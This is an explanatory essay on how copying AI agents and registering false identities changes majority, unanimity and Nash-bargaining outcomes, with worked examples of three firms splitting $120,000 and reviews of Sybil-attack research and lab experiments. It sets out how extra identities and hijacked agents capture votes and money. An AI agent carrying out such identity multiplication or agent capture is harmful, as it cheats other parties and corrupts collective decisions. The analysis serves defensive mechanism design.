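# Agent copying and false identities in bargaining that counts heads

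## Counting heads when agents can be copied

Many rules for group decisions count participants. A committee decides by a majority of its members, a joint contract binds only when every party has signed, and heirs may each get an equal share of an estate. These rules rest on the unstated assumption that the number of participants is hard to change, because one person cannot attend a meeting as several people. But whoever controls an AI agent can easily start more instances of it, for little more than the price of the computing power, and register each one as a separate participant. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers have all studied what happens to voting and bargaining when one party can become many.

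An *agent* is a software system that acts in a negotiation or a vote, for itself or for someone else. Its *principal* is the person, firm or state it acts for. A *copy* is a further running instance of the same agent that starts with the same goals, though it may diverge from the original as it reads and acts. An *identity* is a name or account that the rules count as one participant, regardless of who controls it. A *headcount rule* is a rule whose outcome depends on how many identities take part or agree. The people who adopt a headcount rule usually intend each principal to count once, but the rule counts identities, so a principal can be counted more than once if copies of its agent hold separate identities.

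### Three parties and a sum of money

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, jointly own a set of data, and a buyer offers $120,000 for it if they first agree how to divide the money. Such an agreement is a *settlement*. A firm's *disagreement payoff* is what it gets if there is no settlement. The *surplus* is the settlement's total value to the parties minus the sum of their disagreement payoffs. In the basic version of the example, all three disagreement payoffs are zero, so the surplus is the whole $120,000. If A could sell its own part of the data elsewhere for $30,000, its disagreement payoff would be $30,000 and the surplus would be $90,000. An equal split of that surplus would leave A with $60,000 and the others with $30,000 each.

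Copies do not affect this calculation. A firm with ten agents in the negotiation owns the same data as before, and the buyer offers the same price. If the sale goes through, B and C together lose whatever A gains by copying.

Under *majority rule*, a proposal passes when more than half of the identities accept it. Any two of the three firms can therefore pass a division, even one that leaves the third with nothing. Under a *unanimity requirement*, a proposal passes only if every participant accepts it, and otherwise the status quo stands. C can block a division that offers it $5,000, but then it does not receive that money.

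A rule can count heads when it decides who may vote, when it decides who may propose, and when it divides the gains by giving a set amount to each participant. Many models of bargaining draw the next proposer at random, and a party's chance of being drawn is its *recognition probability*. Proposing is valuable because the proposer can keep whatever is left after offering the others just enough to get them to accept.

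If A registers *k* extra copies while B and C keep one identity each, A holds *k* + 1 of the *k* + 3 identities. That fraction is A's share of the votes, its recognition probability if the draw is among identities, and its share of the money if the parties divide it per head.

| Extra copies | A's identities | Votes A still needs for a majority | Chance that A proposes next | A's money, divided per head | B's and C's money, each |
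|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1/3 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1/2 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 3/5 | $72,000 | $24,000 |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2/3 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| 9 | 10 of 12 | 0 | 5/6 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Each extra copy brings A more money, but less than the one before. The first adds $20,000, the second $12,000 and the third $8,000. Voting power instead rises in jumps. Under majority rule, two extra copies give A a majority by itself, and further copies add no more voting power. Under a unanimity requirement, the extra votes themselves don't help A, because a single identity could already block any division. Any gain must then come from the copies' role in making proposals or dividing the money.

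### Two names for one trick

The manipulation has two names because two fields discovered it separately, auction theorists first. *A Limitation of the Generalized Vickrey Auction in Electronic Commerce* (Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara, 1999) examined bidders who submit several bids under fictitious names and called these false-name bids.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which a second name saves a bidder money even though nobody votes. Two goods are for sale, and each winner pays the loss in value that its presence causes the other bidders. One bidder values each good at 7 and the pair at 14. A rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12, the value the rival loses. If the first bidder instead uses two names, each bidding 7 for a different good, the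 auction treats them as separate bidders. If one name were absent, the remaining bidders would get 12 in value. With it present, they get 7, from the good that goes to the other name, so each name pays 5. The total payment falls from 12 to 10 because the formula counts the bidder's own gain under the other name as a benefit to someone else.

The better-known term comes from computer security. Peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers share work without a central server, rely on redundancy for protection. For example, they store a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. That protection fails if one machine poses as several. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguished the *entity*, which actually exists at the other end of a connection, from the *identity* it presents, and called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. Brian Zill,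 a colleague at Microsoft Research, had suggested the name after Flora Schreiber's *Sybil* (1973), a case study of a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur also argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out such attacks under realistic conditions.

Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe false-name manipulation and the Sybil attack as closely related. In their voting example, one voter faces two opponents under majority rule, registers two more identities, and wins by three votes to two. Research on the two problems differs mainly in the attacker it assumes. Douceur's attacker is a faulty machine that may do anything its resources allow, whereas the game theorists' manipulator is self-interested and will use a second name only if it benefits from doing so, so there may be rules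 under which it never does.

### Who is really at the table

B and C may find themselves facing four identities that always vote together. Quite different facts could lie behind that.

A single agent may be answering under four names. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the simplest case, in which an agent registers several times with whatever service issues identities. The extra identities don't add another running agent or another party with an interest in the result.

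There may instead be four real copies, each running with its own context and able to work on something different at the same moment. All four still start from the same goals and, if A launched them, serve one principal. Outsiders often cannot tell copies from mere names. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human principals, or close to 90 agents per person, according to Reid and colleagues. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of people, but the ratio does not show how many of those accounts had a separate running agent behind them.

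Another possibility is that A has found allies. It may have paid outsiders to join and vote its way, or persuaded existing participants, which is ordinary politics. Yokoo and colleagues treat false names as a very restricted subclass of collusion that is easier to carry out, since a new e-mail address costs little. A hired ally has its own interests, so it can ask for more money, change sides or tell B what is going on. With software, a worse variant is for the attacker to take over agents that belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment on debates among AI agents in which a controlled minority argued confidently and brought the other agents round to the attacker's chosen conclusion. An identity check would not detect this, because every agent has a genuine and separate principal.

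Finally, the four may be independent parties using the same AI model. They have different principals and interests, so they count as four when dividing money, but they may count as fewer when weighing evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines a report Z as redundant when I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, which means that Z adds no information about the unknown fact Θ beyond what the earlier reports R provide. Reports from agents that share a model need not be wholly redundant, but their errors can be correlated. When Bara had one language model read the same material repeatedly, the errors in its readings had an estimated correlation of 0.72.

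Giving each principal one vote would solve the problems of false names and copies, but not of bought or hijacked votes. Independent users of a common model would still have one vote each, which is right in a dispute over money. If the four were instead a panel of experts on a question of fact, the same rule would overcount them.

### What copying adds to an old problem

People have long stuffed ballots and invented supporters. Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Copying agents removes the limit that time and energy used to set.

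The less an extra identity costs, the more of them a party has reason to add. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero and says an adversary can start thousands by program. If the three firms divide the $120,000 per head and A already holds *n* identities, one more brings A another $240,000 / ((*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)). If each extra identity cost $1,000, perhaps the fee of a human stand-in, A would stop at about 13, and B and C would get $8,000 each. At one cent each, A would stop at roughly 4,900 after spending $49, and B and C would get about $24 each.

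So even an expensive identity is worth buying when the pot is large. Cheap identities make a bigger difference in small disputes, where cheating was once not worth the expense. In this example, the first copy is always worth a sixth of the pot. For a pot of $120 that is $20, which would not cover a stand-in's fee but would cover many program calls.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever hardware is available, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. In a negotiation, the relevant period is even shorter. Under majority rule with open registration, a party that can see how the others have voted can work out how many votes it lacks and add that many before the poll closes.

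The least familiar thing that copying adds is that copies can do work. A false name has no one behind it to do any, so a group can expose it by asking every member to contribute. The scheme in *Deliberative Curation* relies partly on this test. It gives a new identity only a minimum weight, which rises only if the identity makes contributions that pass review. The work needed to raise *m* false identities therefore grows in proportion to *m*. That is close to prohibitive for a human manipulator, since each persona needs hours of real work. Someone with copies needs computing time instead, which also grows in proportion to *m*, but the copies' work may be good enough to pay for it. A large enough number of identities can also outweigh the established members while staying at minimum weight.

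Four copies can also argue A's case in four styles, from four apparent starting points, and a listener who counts voices will come away too sure. Bara measured a similar effect by holding the underlying evidence fixed, raising the number of AI-written reports on it from 1 to 32, and combining the reports as though they were independent. The range meant to contain the true value did so 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32. These reports were honest, so a party that chose its reports to mislead could presumably do more damage.

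### One person, one vote

So far the copies have been A's tools, with no claim to a say of their own. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds that might have such a claim because their interests matter for their own sake. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if these minds could reproduce at will, democratic principles would entitle their enormous supermajority to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights.

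Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once society can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, it must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. The law professor Ryan Calo had posed much the same dilemma earlier. Quoted in *robot rights rule* (2015), Calo asked whether a sentient machine should lose the right to copy itself or the right to take part in democracy. In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo's example was an AI that can make 10 million versions of itself every second, which raises the question of whether each version gets a vote.

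The choice follows from three assumptions: every mind has a vote, anyone may create minds, and the creator can settle in advance how they will vote. Together they allow whoever owns the most hardware to control elections by creating voters. This depends heavily on whether the creator can reliably fix those votes. Copies that could reconsider after they start would be of little use to someone trying to control an election, so a ban on building in fixed loyalties might be enough. Such a ban would be one way of regulating creation.

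For changing the vote, Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what people would accept if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves. They expect that constitutions would then change so that contests did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change is to make the creator share its own voting power with its copies. In the example of the three firms, A and its three extra copies would each hold a quarter of a vote, for a total of one, and B and C would still have one vote each. If the money were divided on the same principle, A and its copies would share $40,000.

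The obvious objection is that a quarter of a vote looks like second-class citizenship. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They answer that equal status does not require equal treatment in every respect. They suggest, for instance, that copies from illegal mass-replication might face limits on their political power, to weaken the incentive to make them. Unequal treatment is easier to accept for a copy made last week to swing a vote than for one that has lived apart from its creator for years and come to want other things. A negotiating agent that only carries out A's instructions raises no such difficulty, because it represents A's interest and A already has a vote. In both settings, though, a shared vote depends on knowing who made which copy, because a copy that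 registers as unrelated to its creator keeps a whole vote.

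## What extra copies gain under majority rule

To win a yes-or-no vote when every opponent has one identity and votes against it, a party needs one more identity than it has opponents. Against 100 opponents, it would need 101. Usually the other voters disagree among themselves, and the party needs far fewer. If each of 100 other voters is independently as likely to vote yes as no, a party with one identity wins 54% of the time. With 11 identities it wins 86% of the time, and with 21 it wins 98%.

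These figures assume that a party's copies all vote the same way. Running on the same model does not ensure this. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 represent three groups in separate calls and told it in each call to get the best payoff for that group. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played under two conditions, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers. At least one group lost points under each of the 15, and each time two instances of the model outvoted the third. The copies of A's agent vote together because they serve the same principal, so A acts as one player with several votes. How much A gains also depends on whether B and C know this and whether they add copies in reply. For now, we assume that they know but do not add copies.

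### Dividing a sum by majority

Votes on how to divide money have no obvious winner, because for any division some majority would do better under another one. The usual way to predict the result is a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. It works in rounds:

1. A random draw picks one party, which proposes a division of the money.
2. All parties vote on the proposal as it stands. If a majority accepts, they divide the money and the game ends.
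3. If the proposal fails, a new round starts with a new draw. A dollar in the next round is worth only δ dollars now, where the *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1.

A party votes yes if the offer is at least as good as waiting, and waiting is worth δ times the share it expects at the start of the next round. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, derives this threshold for a general version of the procedure, in which some parties may propose more often than others. The proposer therefore forms a majority with the partners whose thresholds add up to the least, offers each partner exactly its threshold, and gives the other parties nothing. The solution assumes that parties neither reward nor punish earlier offers. If they did, many other outcomes would be possible.

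Suppose *n* is odd, every party has one identity, and all are equally likely to propose. Let *v* be a party's expected share before the draw. The proposer has to buy (*n* − 1)/2 votes at δ*v* each, and every other party has an even chance of selling its vote. So

*v* = (1/*n*) × [1 − δ*v*(*n* − 1)/2] + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ½δ*v*

The terms containing δ*v* cancel, which leaves *v* = 1/*n*.

Each of the three firms thus expects $40,000, a third of the $120,000. But at δ = 0.9, the proposer actually keeps $84,000, pays one other firm $36,000 and leaves the last with nothing. Squintani notes in the lecture *Models of Elections* that the proposer's advantage grows with the number of members and is smaller under an open rule, which lets members amend the proposal. But Britz and Gersbach (2026) found in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* that open rules tend to bring longer delays and less equal divisions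 than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

### The first copy makes A a veto player

Now suppose A registers one copy and the draw is among identities. A holds two of the four votes, and a strict majority is three. A needs B or C to pass a proposal, but B and C cannot pass one without A. This makes A a *veto player*, a participant without whom no winning coalition can form.

Let *a* be A's expected share, and *b* the expected share of B and of C. A proposes half the time and pays δ*b* to one of the others. B and C each propose a quarter of the time and must pay δ*a* to A. This gives

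*a* = ½(1 − δ*b*) + ½δ*a*

*b* = ¼(1 − δ*a*) + ¼δ*b*

The last term covers the quarter of cases in which A proposes and picks B rather than C. Since *a* + 2*b* = 1, the solution is *a* = (2 − δ)/(4 − 3δ) and *b* = (1 − δ)/(4 − 3δ). At δ = 0.9, A expects 11/13 of the money, and B and C each expect 1/13. As a check, the first equation gives ½(12.1/13) + ½(9.9/13) = 11/13, and the second gives ¼(3.1/13) + ¼(0.9/13) = 1/13.

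A single copy raises A's expected payment from $40,000 to about $101,500 and lowers B's and C's to about $9,200 each. If the firms divided the money per head, the same copy would bring A only $60,000. A can wait because no deal can leave it out, while B and C each risk A settling with the other.

Requiring a *strict* majority matters a great deal here. If half the votes were enough, A could pass its own proposals without help, but B and C could also pass theirs without A, and would, because each would accept less for its vote than A would. A would then expect only half the money.

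With three identities out of five, A has a majority by itself and takes the whole $120,000 whenever it proposes. B or C proposes the other two fifths of the time, and A then accepts slightly less than everything to avoid a delay. At δ = 0.9, A's expected share is 15/16. In most real bodies, a majority can bring its own proposal to a vote whenever it wants, and then A takes everything. Either way, most of the gain comes from the first copy.

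### Votes and proposal turns

The copy gives A an extra vote and more turns to propose. To separate the two effects, suppose first that the proposer is drawn from the principals, so each firm proposes a third of the time, but the copy still votes. A's expected share is then (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ), which at δ = 0.9 is 11/15, or $88,000. If instead the proposer is drawn from the identities but each principal has one vote, A proposes half the time and any two firms make a majority. A's expected share is then (2 − δ)/(4 − δ), which at δ = 0.9 is 11/31, or about $42,600, barely more than A would get without the copy.

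The extra turns bring so little because A, expecting to propose again soon, holds out for a larger share in return for its vote. B and C therefore stop making offers to A and deal with each other. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) derived that, without discounting, the gain from proposing more often and the loss from receiving fewer offers cancel exactly. If any two of three parties make a majority, each expects a third of the money however often it proposes. They state this for all odds of proposing, but it can hold only while no party has more than half the turns. A party that proposed 80% of the time and kept two thirds of the money each time would average more than half of it.

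A's expected share with two identities depends on δ as follows:

| δ | Extra turns only | Extra vote only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 73% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 34% | 96% | 98% |

When a failed vote destroys much of the money, the right to propose is valuable and a veto is worth less, since using it destroys that money. At δ = 0 the first proposal is the only chance of a deal, and the extra vote adds nothing. Software agents can complete a round of offers in seconds, so δ will usually be close to 1 unless something outside the negotiation makes delay expensive. When δ is close to 1, drawing proposers by principal would do little to protect B and C while A's copy still had a vote.

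In the model in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (2024), the parties compete for the next turn to propose by putting in effort, rather than getting it by lottery. A firm with many copies could probably put in more effort than its rivals, even if the rules allowed it only one identity.

### More parties and higher quotas

With more opponents, A needs more copies before it gets a veto. Suppose A faces four other parties with one identity each, at δ = 0.9 and with the draw among identities:

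| A's identities | Votes needed to pass | A's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3 | 20% |
| 2 of 6 | 4 | 33% |
| 3 of 7 | 4 | 43% |
| 4 of 8 | 5 | 89% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 93% |

With up to three identities, A's expected share equals its share of the votes. The other four agents can still form a majority without A, which limits what it can ask for. With a fourth identity, A gains a veto because the others can no longer form a majority without it. Under a strict majority rule, A always gains this veto at *n* − 1 identities, when it has as many votes as everyone else together. A few copies therefore bring only a moderate gain in a large group.

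Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2005), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, found that expected payoffs are generally proportional to voting weight, except when there are many voters with high weights. But Montero, in *Proportional Payoffs in Legislative Bargaining with Weighted Voting*, pointed out that payoffs may depart substantially from proportionality in the smaller games that arise in practice. The jump from 43% to 89% is one such departure.

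Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, proved the starker result that, in committees with veto players, everyone else earns nothing in equilibrium. The three firms approach that outcome as δ approaches 1. Winter also studied weakening a veto player with a deadline or a larger committee. Enlarging the group can sharply reduce what copies gain. If an independent fourth owner with one vote joined the firms while A held two identities, the three others could pass a proposal without A. A's expected share would fall from 85% to 40%, and B and C would each expect 20% instead of 8%, despite sharing the money with a fourth owner.

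Raising the quota has the opposite effect. Against 100 opponents with one identity each, a party needs this many identities:

| Votes needed to pass | To block alone | To pass alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 100 | 101 |
| At least 2/3 | 51 | 200 |
| At least 3/4 | 34 | 300 |

A high quota makes it harder for A to dictate the result, but A can get most of the money just by being able to block proposals. With three identities against four other parties, A expects 43% of the money under a simple majority and 80% if a proposal needs two thirds of the votes. Groups often adopt supermajorities to protect minorities, but these rules can instead help an agent that uses copies. The exception is unanimity, under which extra votes add nothing.

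### What people do with a bloc of votes

Several laboratory experiments have given one player a bloc of votes, as copying does for A. For *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (2009), Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton had 160 students divide 120 points in small groups. In one version, one player had three votes, two others had two each, and a proposal needed five, so the winning coalitions were the same as when A holds two of four votes. All three players were equally likely to propose, and they had up to 20 rounds to agree, without discounting. The predicted payoff for the player with three votes, who had a veto, was 118 points.

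Veto players got much less, averaging 69.5 points over ten games and 78.7 over the last four, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Paradox of New Members* (2007). When the quota was four votes, any two players could pass a proposal, so the player with three votes had no veto and averaged only 41 points, hardly more than the others. The experimenters also added a fourth player with one vote, which let the weaker players pass a proposal without the strong one. The strong player's average fell to 53 points, and the original weaker players' averages rose from 25 to 30 each.

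Shrinking the money after each failed vote did not close the gap. Sung (2007), in a *Dissertation abstract*, describes veto experiments in which the money shrank by 5% or 50% each time. In the 5% version, the veto player should have kept 92% when proposing and received 80% when someone else proposed. Drouvelis and colleagues report that the actual figures were 62% and 52%, even in coalitions with no more members than they needed to win. *Veto power in committees*, an experimental study, also found that groups with a veto player took longer to decide, and that the other players were much more willing to compromise than the veto player.

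Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, tested a bloc without a veto. Five people divided $60, and one of them held three of the seven votes and three sevenths of the chances to propose. This matches the position of a party with three identities against four others, and it raises the predicted share from 20% to 43%. As proposers, the bloc players kept 72% of the money, or 67% once they had experience, compared with a predicted 86%. But the one-vote players formed coalitions with the bloc player more than 70% of the time, instead of the predicted 25%, and gave it around half the money. Overall, the bloc seems to have averaged roughly half of the $60, somewhat above the prediction. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out larger coalitions, and only six inexperienced and three experienced subjects played the role.

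The experimenters suspected that fairness explained this, because paying one bloc player what it considers decent costs less than paying three separate people. They ran another version in which the bloc player took home only a third of its winnings, as though the rest went to fellow members of a party. The predicted division was the same, but bloc players now got 72% to 73% when they joined a one-vote player's coalition, up from about half. One-vote players dealt with them only about 40% of the time. A is closer to the bloc player in the original version, since it keeps everything its copies win, whereas three human allies would have to share it. But A's agents may have instructions to get as much as possible, in which case they would have no reason to settle for what a person would consider decent.

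Fréchette and colleagues (2003) tested the effects of votes and proposal turns separately. Three players with 45, 45 and 9 votes divided $30, and any two of them made a majority. Among experienced subjects, the large blocs did not ask for significantly more than the small one, whether or not they proposed more often. When proposal turns depended on votes, the 45-vote players offered money to the 9-vote player in 77% of their proposals and to each other in only 47%. This fits the idea that frequent proposers cost more to include in a coalition. Proposers kept about 52% of the money, well short of the predicted two thirds. In another version, with equal votes and a discount factor of δ = 0.5, the predicted share rose to five sixths, but discounting had a much smaller effect than predicted.

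People may fall short of the predicted shares partly because the calculations are hard. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, ran three-player majority games lasting at most one, two or three rounds. When Caltech students sought the vote of a player in a weak position, they proposed to keep an average of 77% of the money in one-round games but only just over half in three-round games. Students at the University of California, Irvine, who come from a pool with lower average mathematics scores, already turned to equal splits in the two-round games. Agents that calculate reliably could come closer to the predicted shares. But proposers also had good reason to be generous, because voters in the longer games were more likely to reject unequal offers. A's copies would meet the same resistance if B and C were represented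 by people, or by agents that vote as people do.

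## What extra copies gain when everyone must agree

If the three firms must all agree on how to divide the $120,000, A already has a veto, and copies add nothing to it. B and C also have vetoes, so the copies cannot outvote them. A's first copy therefore doesn't bring the jump in power that made it so valuable under majority rule.

Extra identities can still raise the share of a party that already has a veto, if shares depend on how many identities are bargaining. They can also give a seat, and with it a veto, to someone who had neither.

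### The Nash bargaining solution

Unanimity alone does not determine the division, because all three firms prefer any division that pays each of them something to no sale at all. The usual prediction is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Let *xᵢ* be what party *i* gets and *dᵢ* its disagreement payoff. Among the feasible outcomes that leave no party below its disagreement payoff, the solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

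(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂) … (*xₙ* − *dₙ*)

Nash showed that for two parties this is the only solution with four properties. *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution* (Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski, 2010) lists them as scale invariance, symmetry, efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Scale invariance means that the units used to measure a party's payoff make no difference. Symmetry means that parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Efficiency means that no other available outcome is better for everyone. Independence means that removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice. Ray and Vohra (2025) note that the solution extends easily to any number of parties.

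With zero disagreement payoffs and a fixed sum, the product of the shares is largest when they are equal, so each firm gets $40,000. The symmetry property gives parties in the same position the same payoff, so if every identity counts as a party, A's copy gets as much as B.

Let *k* now be the total number of A's identities, including the original. Suppose first that each identity wants money for itself. Then there are *k* + 2 bargainers, each gets 1/(*k* + 2) of the money, and A's identities together get *k*/(*k* + 2).

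Now suppose that they all want money for A. Each of A's identities then has the same payoff, A's total share *a*, which appears in the product *k* times. If *b* and *c* are the shares of B and C, the product is *aᵏbc*. B and C split the remainder equally, so the task is to maximise *k* ln *a* + 2 ln(1 − *a*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

*k*/*a* = 2/(1 − *a*), so *a* = *k*/(*k* + 2)

In both cases, A's identities together get 1/3 of the money ($40,000) if there is one, 1/2 ($60,000) if there are two and 3/5 ($72,000) if there are three. A would get the same amounts if the parties had agreed to divide the money per head, but they have made no such agreement here.

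If the copy keeps its own winnings, the original gets $30,000 instead of the $40,000 it would have received without the copy. Copying therefore benefits only someone who collects the copies' shares. Copies that want money for themselves get the same total as copies with a common principal if payoffs are proportional to money, as we assume here, or more generally if 1% more money always raises a payoff by the same percentage. They get a larger total if each further 1% of money raises the payoff by a smaller percentage.

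An outside offer changes little. If A could sell its part of the data elsewhere for $30,000, a copy would raise A's payment from $60,000 to $75,000. A's share of the $90,000 surplus would rise from a third to a half, but the $30,000 would still be added only once because A has only one set of data to sell.

### A seat for an outsider

Suppose a fourth firm, D, owns none of the data. If registration is open and the sale needs the consent of every registered identity, D can register once and expect a quarter of the money, or $30,000. A, B and C would each lose $10,000. If A registers its first copy instead, the copy also gets $30,000, but A's original identity loses $10,000, so A gains only $20,000. Under this rule, an outsider with no claim to the data gains more from one new identity than an owner does.

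D's position is less secure than A's, however. If expulsion also required unanimity, D could veto its own expulsion, but the three owners could abandon the negotiation and start another one without D. If that cost them $6,000 in total, they would have little reason to pay D more than that. The other owners couldn't get rid of A's copy this way, because the new negotiation would need A, and A could refuse to take part without its copy.

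The Nash solution does not account for such moves by part of the group. Ray and Vohra write that there is still no widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus when smaller groups within it can act on their own. The prediction of $30,000 for D therefore applies when the owners cannot start again, for example because they have already signed a contract requiring every registered participant's consent.

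### Headcount as a bargaining weight

In the product *aᵏbc*, A's number of identities appears as an exponent. Economists use the same form when they want to describe parties with unequal bargaining power. The *weighted Nash solution* maximises

(*x*₁ − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*x*₂ − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (*xₙ* − *dₙ*)^*wₙ*

where the weights *w* add up to 1. When the parties divide a sum of money, each one's weight is its share of the surplus.

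Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, characterised the two-party solutions that have all of Nash's properties except symmetry, and showed that they are precisely the solutions that arise from symmetric ones by replicating the players. To give one side a weight of 2/3, we can replace it with two players who each receive its payoff and let them bargain with one opponent under the ordinary Nash solution. For a weight of 7/10, we put seven players on that side and three on the other. Ratios of whole numbers can approximate any other weight as closely as we like.

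Bargaining weights usually stand for advantages that are hard to acquire, such as patience. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, recall the standard result that when two parties take turns making offers in quick succession, their relative discount factors determine the weights. If A adds a second identity against one opponent, A gets two thirds of the surplus. To get the same share through patience, A would need an opponent who discounts future money at twice A's rate.

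### The joint-bargaining paradox

If splitting into several bargainers raises a party's share, merging into one should lower it. Suppose B and C appoint a joint negotiator, so that only two bargainers have to agree. A now gets $60,000, the same as if it had added one copy of itself, and B and C get $30,000 each instead of $40,000.

The same thing happens in larger groups. When *m* of *n* equal parties merge, their combined share changes from *m*/*n* to 1/(*n* − *m* + 1). The new share is smaller whenever (*m* − 1)(*n* − *m*) is positive, which is true of every merger that leaves someone out. In 1977, John Harsanyi described the possibility that a person can do worse as a member of a coalition than alone. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga call this the joint-bargaining paradox in *Bargaining and membership*.

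Workers can still gain by forming a trade union despite this result, because an employer can usually hire one worker without another, so workers who bargain separately don't each have a veto. Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, found that forming a coalition is unprofitable in *pure bargaining*, where the parties gain nothing unless all of them agree, but can be profitable in other kinds of bargaining. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, they showed that two players on the same side of separate markets can gain bargaining power by combining. Their leading example is cable operators that negotiate with broadcasters in different places.

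Chae and Heidhues treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, write the result as a weighted Nash solution in which each member of a group of *c* has an exponent of 1/*c*. Each group's exponents add up to 1, so each group gets an equal share of a fixed sum. If A's identities form one group, A gets $40,000 again, however many identities there are. The formula that penalises B and C for working together would therefore cancel A's gain from copying. Applying it fairly requires knowing which groups consist of separate principals.

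A could not be trusted to supply that information. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study a game in which each member of a group chooses whether to stay or to leave and bargain alone. When everyone must agree and there are *p* groups, a member of a group of *m* people gets a share of 1/(*pm*) by staying and 1/(*p* + 1) by leaving. Leaving gives the member more whenever *m* and *p* are both at least 2. If A declares its two identities as one group, there are three groups and A gets a third of the money. If it says one of them is independent, there are four groups and A gets two of the four shares, or half the money.

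### The right to talk

Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox through "rights to talk". In Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga's summary, a group that bargains as one player replaces several of these rights with one, which benefits outsiders.

Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. In each round of the model, a randomly chosen member of each coalition proposes a division to the other members. If the members of every coalition approve their own proposal, a second lottery selects one of these proposals and the other coalitions vote on it. After a rejection, either the same parties try again or the proposing coalition drops out.

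In an earlier version of the model, each coalition had the same chance in the second lottery. Vidal-Puga instead makes the chance proportional to the coalition's size, so players don't lose proposal turns by joining one. In an example with three players, two of them expect 1.135 each if they bargain alone. If they join forces and each coalition has the same chance to propose, they expect only 1.125 each. If the chance is proportional to size, they expect 1.167 each, and the third player's payoff falls from 2.917 to 2.854. The paradox disappears in this example, and in the published version, Vidal-Puga (2012) showed that it disappears in all convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one.

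Vidal-Puga's rule protects people who organise, but it would also reward A for copying. In a case from the 2005 paper that closely resembles copying, two players must agree on how to divide a dollar, and each expects half. Then one of them teams up with a third player who contributes nothing to any coalition. The share of the player left out falls to 4/12, while the partners get 7/12 and 1/12. The partners' total of two thirds is also what two identities get against one under the Nash solution.

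Vidal-Puga argues that a player who contributes nothing may still have bargaining power, though many theorists would object that such a player should not affect the division. In an example quoted to support the argument, someone says that they must first check with their husband or wife, so the other side has two people to convince. The argument is less persuasive for copies, because a copy with the same goals and information will accept whatever the original accepts, and convincing both is no harder than convincing one. Any gain for A comes from the extra turns to propose.

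*On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem* (Imai and Watanabe, 2005) also shows that turns in the bargaining matter more than joining forces. Before bargaining begins, players can form coalitions and agree to redistribute their winnings, but each player still makes and answers proposals individually. Everyone ends up in one large coalition with the same expected payoff as if they had bargained alone. A's copies are like a coalition that has promised all its winnings to one member. The promise does not change the total, so A gets the sum of what the copies would have won separately.

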